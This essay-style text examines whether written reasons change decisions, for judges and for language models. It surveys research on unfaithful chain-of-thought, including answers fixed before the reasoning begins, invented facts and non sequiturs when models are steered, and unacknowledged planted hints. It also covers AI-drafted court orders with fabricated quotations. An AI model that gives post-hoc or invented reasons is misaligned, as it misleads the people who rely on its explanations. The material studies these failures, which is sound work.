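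VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials, applies the same idea to harder decisions (*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, 2026). A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then decides whether the patient is eligible. It also finds the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision. VERDICT gives these conditions as its reasons, so changing them must reverse the decision. If a patient is both too old and too ill for a trial, the decision is overdetermined, but the solver lists both problems because both would have to change.

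Ordinary language models did much worse on this test. After a model rejected a patient, the researchers had another model rewrite the record to remove the stated reasons, then asked the first model again. The decision changed in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Asking one model to list exactly what would need to change raised its rate only from 49% to 58%. A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records found that only about 80% were valid, but the faulty records are unlikely to account for the whole shortfall.

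VERDICT was more accurate than the other systems on both sets of patients. A clinician preferred its explanations to another system's in 13 of 16 cases and found the other three equal. However, the patients were fictional, and the guarantee covers only the formal conditions. If the language model misreads the record, the solver will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise. In one set of 363 decisions, the researchers traced 10 errors to mistakes in translation and 31 to differences over how to treat missing information.

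In a similar system for deposits, a language model would decide whether the tenant signed the inventory, whether the stain went beyond ordinary wear and whether his account was credible. A program would then apply the law to those findings. The signed inventory would affect the verdict as the program specified, and the program would have no condition for the tenant's manner. But his rudeness could still lead the model to mark his account as not credible, much as Frank feared that a witness's nervous tic might sway a judge's findings of fact. The operator could test the credibility finding separately by giving the model a polite version of the letter with the same evidence and checking whether it still marked his account as not credible.

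## Whether writing reasons changes a judge's verdict

Many judges believe that writing an opinion helps make the verdict depend on the stated reasons. They report that a judge who cannot justify a result on paper sometimes abandons it. Nobody can guarantee this dependence by having a program work out a judge's verdict from her reasons.

### Results that "won't write"

Wald (1995) wrote *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* after sixteen years on the federal appeals court in Washington. She thought the real test of a result came after the judges had voted, when one of them tried to reason it out on paper. That judge knew she would have to answer for the logic and might agonise over the opinion for weeks or months. Wald said it was "not so unusual" for the judge writing the opinion to change the rationale or even the result because "it just won't write".

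*Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects similar testimony. Alvin Rubin, another federal appeals judge, believed that most judges had had this experience. Richard Posner explained that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may seem half-baked when written down, partly because the writer begins to wonder how an audience would react.

Wald makes these changes sound more common than Schauer did, but she counted changes of rationale as well as changes of result. Oldfather expects writing to change the reasons more often than it changes who wins. A judge who finds that an argument fails when she writes it out, and replaces it with another for the same party, has not changed her verdict. Wald also admitted, much as Hutcheson did, that in virtually all cases the judge shapes her material and chooses her words to lead up to the result.

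Judges can often avoid the test of writing a full opinion, and they have a reason to avoid it when they want to keep a result that might not survive one. In the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts issued unpublished opinions in about three-quarters of the cases they decided on the merits. Law clerks drafted most of these, usually within hours or days of the argument or the vote. Wald thought that explaining a fixed result so quickly invited "no backward looks or self-doubt". Judges chose which cases to treat this way, and their habits differed widely. One prominent judge on her court wrote 23 published opinions and 31 unpublished ones, while an equally distinguished colleague wrote 34 published and 3 unpublished. Wald had seen judges agree on an unpublished decision to avoid a long public argument about the law.

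### How writing could help or harm

Oldfather used psychology to explain how writing could change a decision. Writers sometimes just put down what they already think. At other times, a writer notices that readers will not understand a key term, tries to define it, and finds that she is unclear about it herself. The judge in Leeds might write that the stain goes beyond ordinary wear, then realise that she cannot say how worn a carpet of that age should be.

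Some experiments with non-judges support this. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs in a strict order, people did better when they explained their thinking aloud. In another set of experiments, people who wrote out their reasoning were less affected by how a problem was worded.

But writing might also entrench a choice the judge has already made. Oldfather suggests that a writer can become so committed to one line of argument that she no longer notices the alternatives. Writing could also act as an "echo chamber" that makes her more confident in a decision without improving it. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett raised a similar concern about a lock-in effect when they defended unexplained rulings.

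Writing can cause a different kind of harm when the important considerations are hard to put into words. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. People who had to explain themselves during a face recognition task performed worse, because they concentrated on features that were easy to describe. People who had to explain their ratings of strawberry jams agreed less with the experts. In two studies by Winston Sieck and colleagues, people who had to justify their judgments in writing became worse at telling good analogies from bad ones, because they focused on surface similarities. The analogy result is the most troubling for lawyers, because a judge deciding whether a precedent applies has to judge how well the earlier case matches the current one.

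Oldfather concludes that writing probably improves most legal decisions, or at worst leaves them unchanged, but may harm those that depend on weighing many facts at once, which trial judges make more often than appeal judges do. He is cautious because the research on written justification is "exceptionally thin" and none of the studies involved judges deciding cases.

The deposit dispute may be one of the cases at risk. Suppose the judge has a sound impression that the tenant is truthful, built up from dozens of small details that she could not list. The inventory is easy to describe, so she gives it more weight than she would if she only had to announce a winner. Her stated reason is then accurate, because the inventory is a real ground of her verdict, but the duty to give reasons has made that verdict worse.

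### The robbed official

Robert Leflar, a law professor and former judge, wrote in 1961 that having to prepare an opinion reduces "snap judgments". Zhuang Liu tested this idea on 145 serving judges from Zhejiang province in his 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*.

The judges read about a case in which three men attacked a Ms Long's car as she drove out of her garage. They smashed the windows, took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in the car and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether the chase was legitimate self-defence (an acquittal) or excessive self-defence (a manslaughter conviction), and then choose a sentence.

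Some of the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribery, so it had no bearing on self-defence. Within each of these two sets, Liu divided the judges at random into three groups. One group decided directly. Another first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. The third had to wait at least a minute before going on to the decision page. These were their average sentences, in years:

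| | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Among the judges who decided directly, the bribe nearly tripled the sentence, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Among those who wrote reasons first, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Concluding that writing removed the bias requires comparing these two differences with each other. The bribe added 0.96 years less when judges wrote first, and this figure, called an interaction, has a standard error of 0.53. If writing had no effect, an interaction at least that large in either direction would appear about 7% of the time. With only 20 to 27 judges in each cell of the table, the data are compatible both with writing having no effect and with it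 cutting the effect of the bribe by two years.

The one-minute wait reduced the difference in sentences by almost the same amount, though this result was slightly weaker statistically. Liu infers that writing helps by making judges deliberate. If so, a judge might get much of the benefit by taking longer, without justifying anything. The conviction rates fit this less well. Knowing about the bribe raised the rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and by 14 among those who waited, while judges who wrote reasons convicted slightly less often when they knew about it. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot show whether writing adds anything to waiting.

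Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64%, compared with 72% for those who decided directly. Liu takes this as a sign that they had begun to question their first reaction. Alternatively, listing the arguments for the opposite verdict may lower anyone's confidence.

Liu's judges wrote about both sides before choosing one, and spent only about two minutes longer on the case than judges who decided directly. A judge who writes an opinion for the winning side after voting is doing something closer to what Oldfather feared. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making judges consider both sides than for the ordinary practice of writing opinions.

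### A lawful reason for a longer sentence

A procedure that made judges ignore everything about the defendant would also have reduced the effect of the bribe. To check for this, Liu gave the same judges a second case, in which an unpaid waiter stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Some of the judges read that the waiter had recently come out of prison for an earlier theft, which calls for a longer sentence under Chinese law.

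This time the extra fact added about a year to the average sentence under all three procedures. The average rose from 3.20 to 4.25 years among judges who decided directly, from 3.32 to 4.32 among those who wrote first, and from 3.33 to 4.17 among those who waited. So writing seems to have reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one.

The comparison is imperfect because Liu changed the writing task. In the theft case, judges explained only why the sentence they planned to give was appropriate. Perhaps that kind of writing would not have weakened the effect of the bribe either. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of several months in either direction.

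### Reasons before the verdict

Another experiment in the dissertation directly tested whether the order of reasons and verdict matters. In the case the judges decided, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the rider to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Half the judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, and the other half gave the verdict first.

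The judges who wrote their reasons first awarded 183,490 yuan on average, compared with 138,402 for those who decided first. If the order made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time. Both groups had to give reasons, so that requirement alone cannot explain the gap. Spamann and Klöhn's judges, who wrote their reasons after deciding, might have been less affected by the general's character if they had written first. Researchers can make the same comparison with a language model by asking for its reasons before or after its answer.

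An audience seemed to matter less. In a related experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and found no detectable effect on the awards. He acknowledges that this publicity may have been too mild. A judge would probably worry more about an appeal court that could overturn the verdict than about a class of students.

Liu regards the larger awards as better decisions because they followed the law, though not everyone would agree that a judge should ignore the rider's poverty. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four preregistered experiments around such "hard cases", where a legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. They tested whether giving reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule. If it does, someone who thinks judges are right to bend rules that produce bad results could consider that a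 drawback.

### Swedish judges and American citizens

*Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) reports a task similar to Liu's, carried out in Sweden, where lay judges sit alongside professional ones. The researchers asked 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges how much a witness's criminal record damaged his credibility in an assault trial. The witness had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. Some judges first wrote down reasons why his record might matter and reasons why it might not.

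Most professional judges gave the conviction no weight, whether or not they wrote reasons. Seven of the 143 who did not write reasons thought it clearly or strongly damaged his credibility, compared with none of the 96 who did. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction. They call this weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so writing reasons may have led them to give the conviction slightly more weight.

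Even the result for professional judges may partly reflect who answered. Fewer judges returned the version that asked for reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who had left the reasons blank. The judges who remained in that group may have been more patient to begin with. There was also little bias to remove, so the study provides little evidence of how judges would handle a fact that provoked them as strongly as Ms Long's bribe.

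The effect of giving reasons probably depends on the kind of bias. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, ran survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. Asking people for reasons did almost nothing to stop them from favouring a policy because their own party had proposed it. It helped more against scope insensitivity, the tendency to pay too little attention to the size of costs and benefits. Asking people to do a cost-benefit analysis did reduce the partisan bias, apparently because they attempted the analysis, whether or not they did it correctly.

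Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure reduces bias only if it disrupts the mental process behind it. Giving reasons may be less effective when the bias affects how people evaluate the evidence. If a judge's dislike of Vuković makes the precedent against him seem persuasive, she can sincerely write that it is persuasive, and writing this gives her no cause to doubt it. But if she is angry about a bribe she knows is irrelevant, she will have trouble citing it as a reason.

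### Officials who could avoid explaining

People in experiments have little to lose by giving a poor explanation. Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, instead studied US federal officials making real purchases. A new rule required them to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only for contracts above a legal value threshold. Stiglitz compared how contracts above and below the threshold changed, and found that the requirement made officials substantially more likely to open a contract to competition, as the law intended.

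This is good evidence that a duty to give reasons can change decisions outside the laboratory. It is less clear that the duty changed how officials thought. They could avoid writing a justification by holding a competition, so they may have chosen that option because it needed no explanation. The requirement also seems to have reduced the number of contracts awarded, and sophisticated organisations arranged for their contracts to fall on the side of the threshold that suited them. Wald's colleagues similarly avoided a public justification when they agreed to leave an opinion unpublished.

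The judge in Leeds has to give reasons whichever side she favours, so she cannot avoid giving them by changing her verdict. If she had to explain herself only when she disbelieved a tenant, the duty would affect her more as it does a procurement official. She might then believe more tenants, including some who were lying.

### When someone else writes the reasons

Any benefit from writing should go mainly to whoever drafts the opinion, often a law clerk. Oldfather thinks that most judges edit their clerks' drafts carefully, but he suspects that editing disciplines a judge's thinking less than writing does. Posner thought that writing creates a link between the unconscious and the pen, and that a judge who does not write loses that link.

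Liu's published research on the robbery case, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), added an experiment on delegation. It found that leaving the reasons to someone else, much as judges leave opinions to clerks, reinforced the judges' biases. One possible explanation is that a judge who expects someone else to find the arguments feels less need to check that there are any. If she then receives a competent draft that supports her decision, she may become more certain of it.

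A good clerk can reduce this danger by telling the judge when a sound opinion can't be written for her verdict. A language model is less likely to do so unless she asks it to look for problems. In a case like the deposit dispute, it can produce a respectable draft for either party within seconds, so she may never get the warning that a failed draft would have given her.

In courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text (Liu and Li, 2024, *How do judges use large language models?*). Liu and Li argue that this could amplify errors by reinforcing what the judge already believed, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed results. Zheng (2026) reported that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. That is about three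 cases every working day, which leaves little time to question a fluent draft. Zheng also reported that dozens of other Chinese cities would adopt the system.

A large trial in Pakistan produced more reassuring results, though it did not test whether AI drafting reinforces bias. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, and their appeal rates fell slightly. Opinions by judges with the assistant contained more text that appeared to be AI-generated. The specific training encouraged judges to use the assistant to improve and summarise text instead of generating whole documents, so they may have done more of the reasoning themselves. The fall in appeals is only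 weak evidence of better verdicts, because a well-written opinion may also discourage a losing party from appealing a bad decision.

In the United States, the documented problems mostly involve false statements in the reasons. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes two federal judges who acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One judge's order attributed fabricated quotations to the defendants and indicated that motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded. Any check of the reasons before the court issued them missed obvious mistakes. The judges may have reached the same verdicts anyway, but drafting the orders had clearly not made anyone in chambers think through those passages.

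Legal Tech Monitor reported in February 2026 that Judge Edith Jones, writing for a federal appeals court, had warned against any public perception that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions. A judge who has finished deciding before anyone starts the draft can argue that she has delegated only the writing. But if Wald was right that the real test of a result comes during the writing, she has also delegated part of the decision.

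Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. These figures include legal research as well as drafting. A judge who wants a model to draft her opinion could write down the best reasons for each side before deciding and asking for the draft. Writing down reasons first took Liu's judges about two extra minutes.

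## Whether writing reasons changes a model's verdict

Judges usually vote first and write their reasons afterwards. A language model's operator can choose the order, and only reasons that the model writes before its verdict can affect that verdict.

Asking for reasons may change a model's verdict even when the verdict comes first, because the request is part of the input. To separate the effect of the request from the effect of the reasoning, an operator would have to run the deposit file without asking for reasons, with the verdict first, and with the reasons first.

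### What the written steps carry

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person who loses his memory every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval he can read the board and add one word. He can finish a long calculation only by writing down partial results, so the writing contributes to his answer. But an onlooker may not be able to tell from it how he got there.

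They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones needs the first five to reach 42, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 before using it. The list would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone else who read it but work just as well for the program.

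This shows only that reasoning text could work as a private code. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found some evidence that it does not in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model's reasoning paraphrased, and its answers were about as accurate as before. Paraphrasing would probably have destroyed a code that depended on the exact wording.

### Cutting the reasoning short

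Lanham's team mainly wanted to know whether the reasoning affected the answer at all. They gave a large model of the time eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's working. In one question, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's working, the model continued from the error and got 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

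Reasoning that changes answers does not always improve them. The model's answers depended more on its reasoning for logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam than for any other question set except algebra, yet reasoning raised its accuracy on the logic questions by only about one percentage point. Larger models mostly depended less on their reasoning, probably because they could answer more questions without it.

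### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a model does not need its reasoning, its answer may be detectable before it writes that reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for such answers inside five small models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible and whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

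The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged this activity separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction. They scored new questions by how closely the model's activity matched that direction. For most models and tasks, a randomly chosen "yes" question scored higher than a randomly chosen "no" question more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Logical deduction was the exception, at 69% to 88%. Reasoning also helped most on that task, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

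An answer can be predictable without being fixed, since any competent reasoning about an easy question would reach the same answer. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the models' activity along the direction they had found, towards the opposite answer. This reversed more than half of the answers. Pushes in random directions also reversed many answers, because a strong enough push makes a model guess, but they were consistently less effective.

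When the researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer, some of the models' explanations contained invented facts that supported it. Others contained true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. These non sequiturs are the best evidence that the answer did not come from the written reasoning, because that reasoning supported a different answer.

However, the researchers kept intervening on the model while it wrote, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's state before the first word had settled the answer. They also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes similar made-up support in three families of models, with less of it on step-by-step mathematics.

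In a deposit case, a careful reader could notice either failure. An invented admission by the tenant would not be in the file, and a list of points in the tenant's favour would not fit a verdict for the landlord. But if the evidence is balanced, a model that already favours the landlord doesn't need to invent anything to justify its verdict.

### Which models revise their answers

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. The questions covered common sense, graduate-level science and the American law school admission test (LSAT). Ordinary chat models changed their answers 25% of the time, and full reasoning models 24%. Distilled models, which developers train on reasoning written by a stronger model, changed theirs 65% of the time. When full reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than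 the chat models to be correcting a mistake.

Reasoning may matter even when it leaves the answer unchanged. A judge may test her hunch against the other side's best argument and still keep the hunch. Similarly, a model's reasoning may lower the probability of its first answer before raising it again. Lewis-Lim's team therefore tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. In the chat models, it barely changed on most tasks but changed more on the graduate-level science questions.

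They also planted suggested answers, as in the hint tests described earlier. In some distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the suggestion still made the suggested answer steadily more likely. In the full reasoning models, the suggested answer was usually likely from the start, even when the reasoning later credited the suggestion. So reasoning can influence a verdict without disclosing its grounds, or the reverse. A tenant who only wants to know why he lost is better served by reasoning that discloses the grounds, even if it didn't influence the verdict.

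### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They estimated each model's eventual answer at many points in its reasoning, in three ways: from its internal activity, by making it answer immediately, and by having another model read the text so far.

On general knowledge questions, the first two methods were highly accurate almost from the beginning, long before the reader could tell which answer was coming, while the models were still writing as if they were working it out. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal state. The mismatch was measured by how differently the accuracy of the internal method and of the reader rose as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the general knowledge questions and 0.012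 on the science ones. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty reduced the mismatch in that model but didn't remove it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a single sentence often takes a model from no clear answer to its final one. In one Google model, this sentence usually came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and in GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. To check that it marked a real change, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS's work on competition mathematics:

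| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept: altered up to the key sentence | Answer kept: altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text after the key sentence clearly matters less, but altering half of its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. Scalena and colleagues studied only cases in which reasoning had made a substantial difference, so their figures do not show how often a model has its answer before it writes anything.

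After the key sentence, the model often appears to doubt or recheck its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that such moments occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence had shifted a lot. A model that writes "wait" was therefore probably uncertain at some point, but it may have settled on its answer before writing the word. If a model finds for the landlord after writing "on the other hand, the tenant says the stain was already there", a reader can't assume that the tenant's account could still have changed the verdict.

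Settling on an answer early does harm only when the answer is wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that in about a third of the cases where one small model reasoned its way to a wrong answer about an image, it had settled on that answer by the midpoint of its reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical model of how this could happen, in which the language model starts from a guess and each new word is then more likely to agree with the guess than to contradict it. This resembles the lock-in effect that worried Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett, except that it happens within a single answer.

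Across these studies, the written steps matter most when a model cannot get the answer without them. A model may not need them to decide who should win the deposit dispute, but it might need them to calculate the award. Suppose a new carpet costs £400 and should last ten years, and the stained one was seven years old. If the landlord can recover only the value of the remaining three years, the award is three-tenths of £400, or £120. With several damaged items of different ages, a model would be much more likely to need written steps, and a mistake in them would be more likely to change the award.

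### Requiring reasons for a verdict

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Katz and Zamir used legal cases in which the rule conflicted with what seemed fair, and found that requiring reasons had little effect on the three models' verdicts, although it does affect people's.

In their earlier work on people, Katz and Zamir described two ways a duty to give reasons might make judges follow the law more strictly. Writing should make a judge deliberate, and she knows that others can hold her to account for what she writes. Accountability has no obvious counterpart in a model, which does not risk embarrassment or a successful appeal. Deliberation applies only if the model writes its reasons before its verdict and has not already settled on one.

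Asking for reasons may also have had little room to change the verdicts. Models told to follow the law already largely ignored fairness, so giving reasons could hardly have made them stricter, and their decisions varied much less than people's. The result is therefore good evidence that asking for reasons does not make these models more flexible, but weaker evidence about its effect in close cases, where a model's verdict might vary between runs.

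Low variability also has a drawback. Among a hundred judges with different dislikes, a rude tenant may draw one who doesn't mind rudeness. But if one model decides every case and is biased against rude tenants, all of them face the same disadvantage.

### Recording the evidence before choosing

A more structured demand may work better than a general request for reasons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied models that evaluate other programs' work. Each evaluator compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences from the text. The researchers kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels:

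- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels correctly stating which kind of program wrote each summary.
- **Flip:** the same labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** an impressive but meaningless badge.
- **Reveal-after:** swapped labels first, then the correct ones.

The study measured a label's pull as the increase in how often the evaluator chose a summary when the label favoured it, compared with when there were no labels. In an invented example, an evaluator that chose a summary 45% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with a favourable one would show a pull of 15 percentage points.

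They then looked at cases where swapping the labels had not changed the verdict, and checked whether the explanation had changed to suit the false label. This check is a useful addition to the earlier tests because a label can distort the stated reasons even when it doesn't affect the verdict. For example, a landlord might win with or without the agent's note in the file, but the note could lead the model to describe the tenant as careless.

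In a dataset of 1,000 summaries, false labels and meaningless badges substantially influenced the evaluators. Extra length and a confident tone also shifted their verdicts and explanations, even when the summaries were otherwise identical.

Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three stages. The evaluator first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source document, and cannot edit these notes later. It then scores each summary using only the notes. Finally, it combines the scores into a ranking. Evaluators were markedly less sensitive to the labels under this procedure than under the ordinary one, in which they chose a summary and justified the choice. The researchers also had evaluators reason through the same four criteria without locking the notes, but thought this still left room for rationalisation.

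The procedure resembles the one that seemed to help Liu's judges, who wrote reasons for both possible verdicts before choosing. Once the notes are fixed, an evaluator can't rewrite them to suit its preference, but it may slant them from the start if it can see the labels while writing. For deposits, an operator could remove the agent's note from the file before the model takes its notes, but not the tenant's tone, which is part of the tenant's evidence. Comparing summaries is also simpler than deciding whom to believe.

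### Reasons written from a known outcome

The order of reasons and verdict can matter during training too. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to decide Chinese criminal cases. Court records contained the facts and the outcome but not the intermediate reasoning in a usable form, so a larger teacher model, which was given the outcome of every case, wrote the reasoning.

When the researchers let the teacher model write freely, it tended to start from the outcome and work backwards to an explanation. They then made it work forwards through four steps: the facts, the relevant statute, the charge and the sentence. They trained one model on each kind of reasoning. To test the two models, lawyers changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The model trained on forward reasoning changed its decision in the legally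 expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 60% for the model trained on backward reasoning.

Part of this gap may come from the four steps, which could have helped the model identify relevant facts whatever the direction of the reasoning. The teacher also knew the outcome in both versions, including the forward one. Even so, a gap of 23 percentage points suggests that a model trained on rationalisations is less sensitive to the facts that should decide a case. If judges write their opinions backwards from the verdict as often as the realists thought, training a model to imitate those opinions could have the same effect.

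### Tests that change what they measure

Many of these experiments alter a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that the alteration itself can change how much the model relies on that reasoning.

Researchers at Brown University had GPT-OSS 20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. To add 111 and 435, for example, it wrote 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit so the second sum began with 611 instead of 511. A model relying on the text should then write 641. Across the steps they tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it gave the original figure about half the time.

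This could mean that the model mostly ignored its own working, but perhaps it normally relied on the text and stopped doing so once the text contained an obvious mistake. When the researchers let it continue freely after an alteration and read 60 of the results, it had openly corrected the error in 44. In another 14, it reached the right answer by adding a pointless extra step or overriding its working. It followed the error to a wrong answer in only two.

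To test this, they controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded its attention on ordinary sums and made it use the same pattern on altered ones, so that it could not shift attention away from the altered number. For the step in the example, the model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. When they used attention patterns recorded from other altered sums, it followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time, so holding attention fixed was not enough to cause the increase.

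It is hard to infer from these figures how much the model relies on its text. The 21.1% is probably too low, because the model reacted to the error. The 73.3% comes from forcing the model to process a mistake as if nothing were wrong, which it would not normally do. The experiment also covered only simple addition, where a wrong digit is easy to detect. A false statement about a carpet would often be harder to detect, unless the file contradicted it.

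This weakens some of the earlier evidence that models ignore their stated reasons. When a supervisor edits a checklist and the model keeps its verdict, the model may have used the original checklist and rejected the edit. Stopping the reasoning early avoids introducing errors, but it measures what the model would answer if interrupted, and the model may use the text differently when it can finish.

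An operator can test whether writing reasons changes a model's verdicts without altering the text of those reasons. She can run each of a few hundred deposit files many times with reasoning first and many times without, then compare the tenant's win rate file by file. Overall averages could hide changes that cancel out, if reasoning helped some tenants and hurt others. The test would not show which of the stated reasons mattered. Asking a judge for a provisional verdict may affect the final one, but the operator can get the model's immediate answer from a separate run, without affecting the run that decides the case.

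## When the law looks behind stated reasons

An operator can test a model's stated reasons by running the case again, but someone who thinks an employer or official gave him a false reason has to persuade a court to investigate. Courts investigate some decision-makers much more readily than others.

### Employers

In 1971, a school board in Mt. Healthy, Ohio, decided not to rehire a teacher named Fred Doyle. Among its reasons, the board wrote that he had called a radio station about a new dress code for teachers and had made an obscene gesture at two pupils. The courts treated the call as protected free speech, but not the gesture.

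In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire Doyle, a teacher, partly because he had called a radio station about a school memo. The US Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that the call was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. If he did, the board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. This same-decision test is the but-for test with the burden of proof on the employer. The Court worried that a weak teacher could otherwise protect his job by saying something controversial just before the board reviewed his contract. The board eventually won.

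Under this test, an employer with two sufficient grounds wins even if one of them was unlawful. In 1991, Congress chose a different rule for discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin. An employee can prove a violation by showing that one of these was a motivating factor. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the employee cannot get damages or his job back, but the employer has still broken the law.

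Few employers write down an unlawful ground as openly as the school board did. Usually the employee has to show that the stated reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. He might show that the employer changed its story or kept a colleague of another race who had done the same thing.

An employee who proves that the employer's stated reason was false may still lose a discrimination claim. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved a halfway house's reasons for dismissing Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, but thought his boss might have had a personal rather than a racial grudge against him. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the judge could reject the claim. An employer can therefore lie about its reasons without breaking discrimination law, provided the real ground was lawful.

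Many federal appeals courts accept a reason that the employer honestly believed, even if it was mistaken. If a manager fires a man for a theft he did not commit, her belief that he committed it may still be her real reason for firing him. But she may have believed it too readily because of his race, perhaps without knowing it. In that case, how she treated other employees suspected of theft would be better evidence than her testimony.

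An employer can't escape liability by citing a reason it discovered after the dismissal. After the *Nashville Banner* newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, aged 62, it learned that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have dismissed her for that. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the newspaper "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have", although what it learned later could limit her compensation.

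### Jury selection

Lawyers in American criminal trials can remove a limited number of potential jurors without having to justify it. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors to use these strikes to remove people because of their race. When the defence objects, the trial judge follows three steps:

1. The defence points to facts suggesting that race was the reason for a strike.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason unrelated to race.
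3. The judge decides whether race in fact motivated the strike.

The reason at step two does not have to be plausible. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a man from the jury for his long, unkempt hair and his beard, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to move on to step three.

*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows what evidence can discredit a stated reason. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times for the murder of four people in the small town of Winona, with the same prosecutor each time. The state's highest court overturned the first three convictions, the third because of racial discrimination in jury selection. The next two trials ended in hung juries. At the sixth, the prosecutor struck five of the six Black prospective jurors he could have struck, and a jury with one Black member convicted Flowers.

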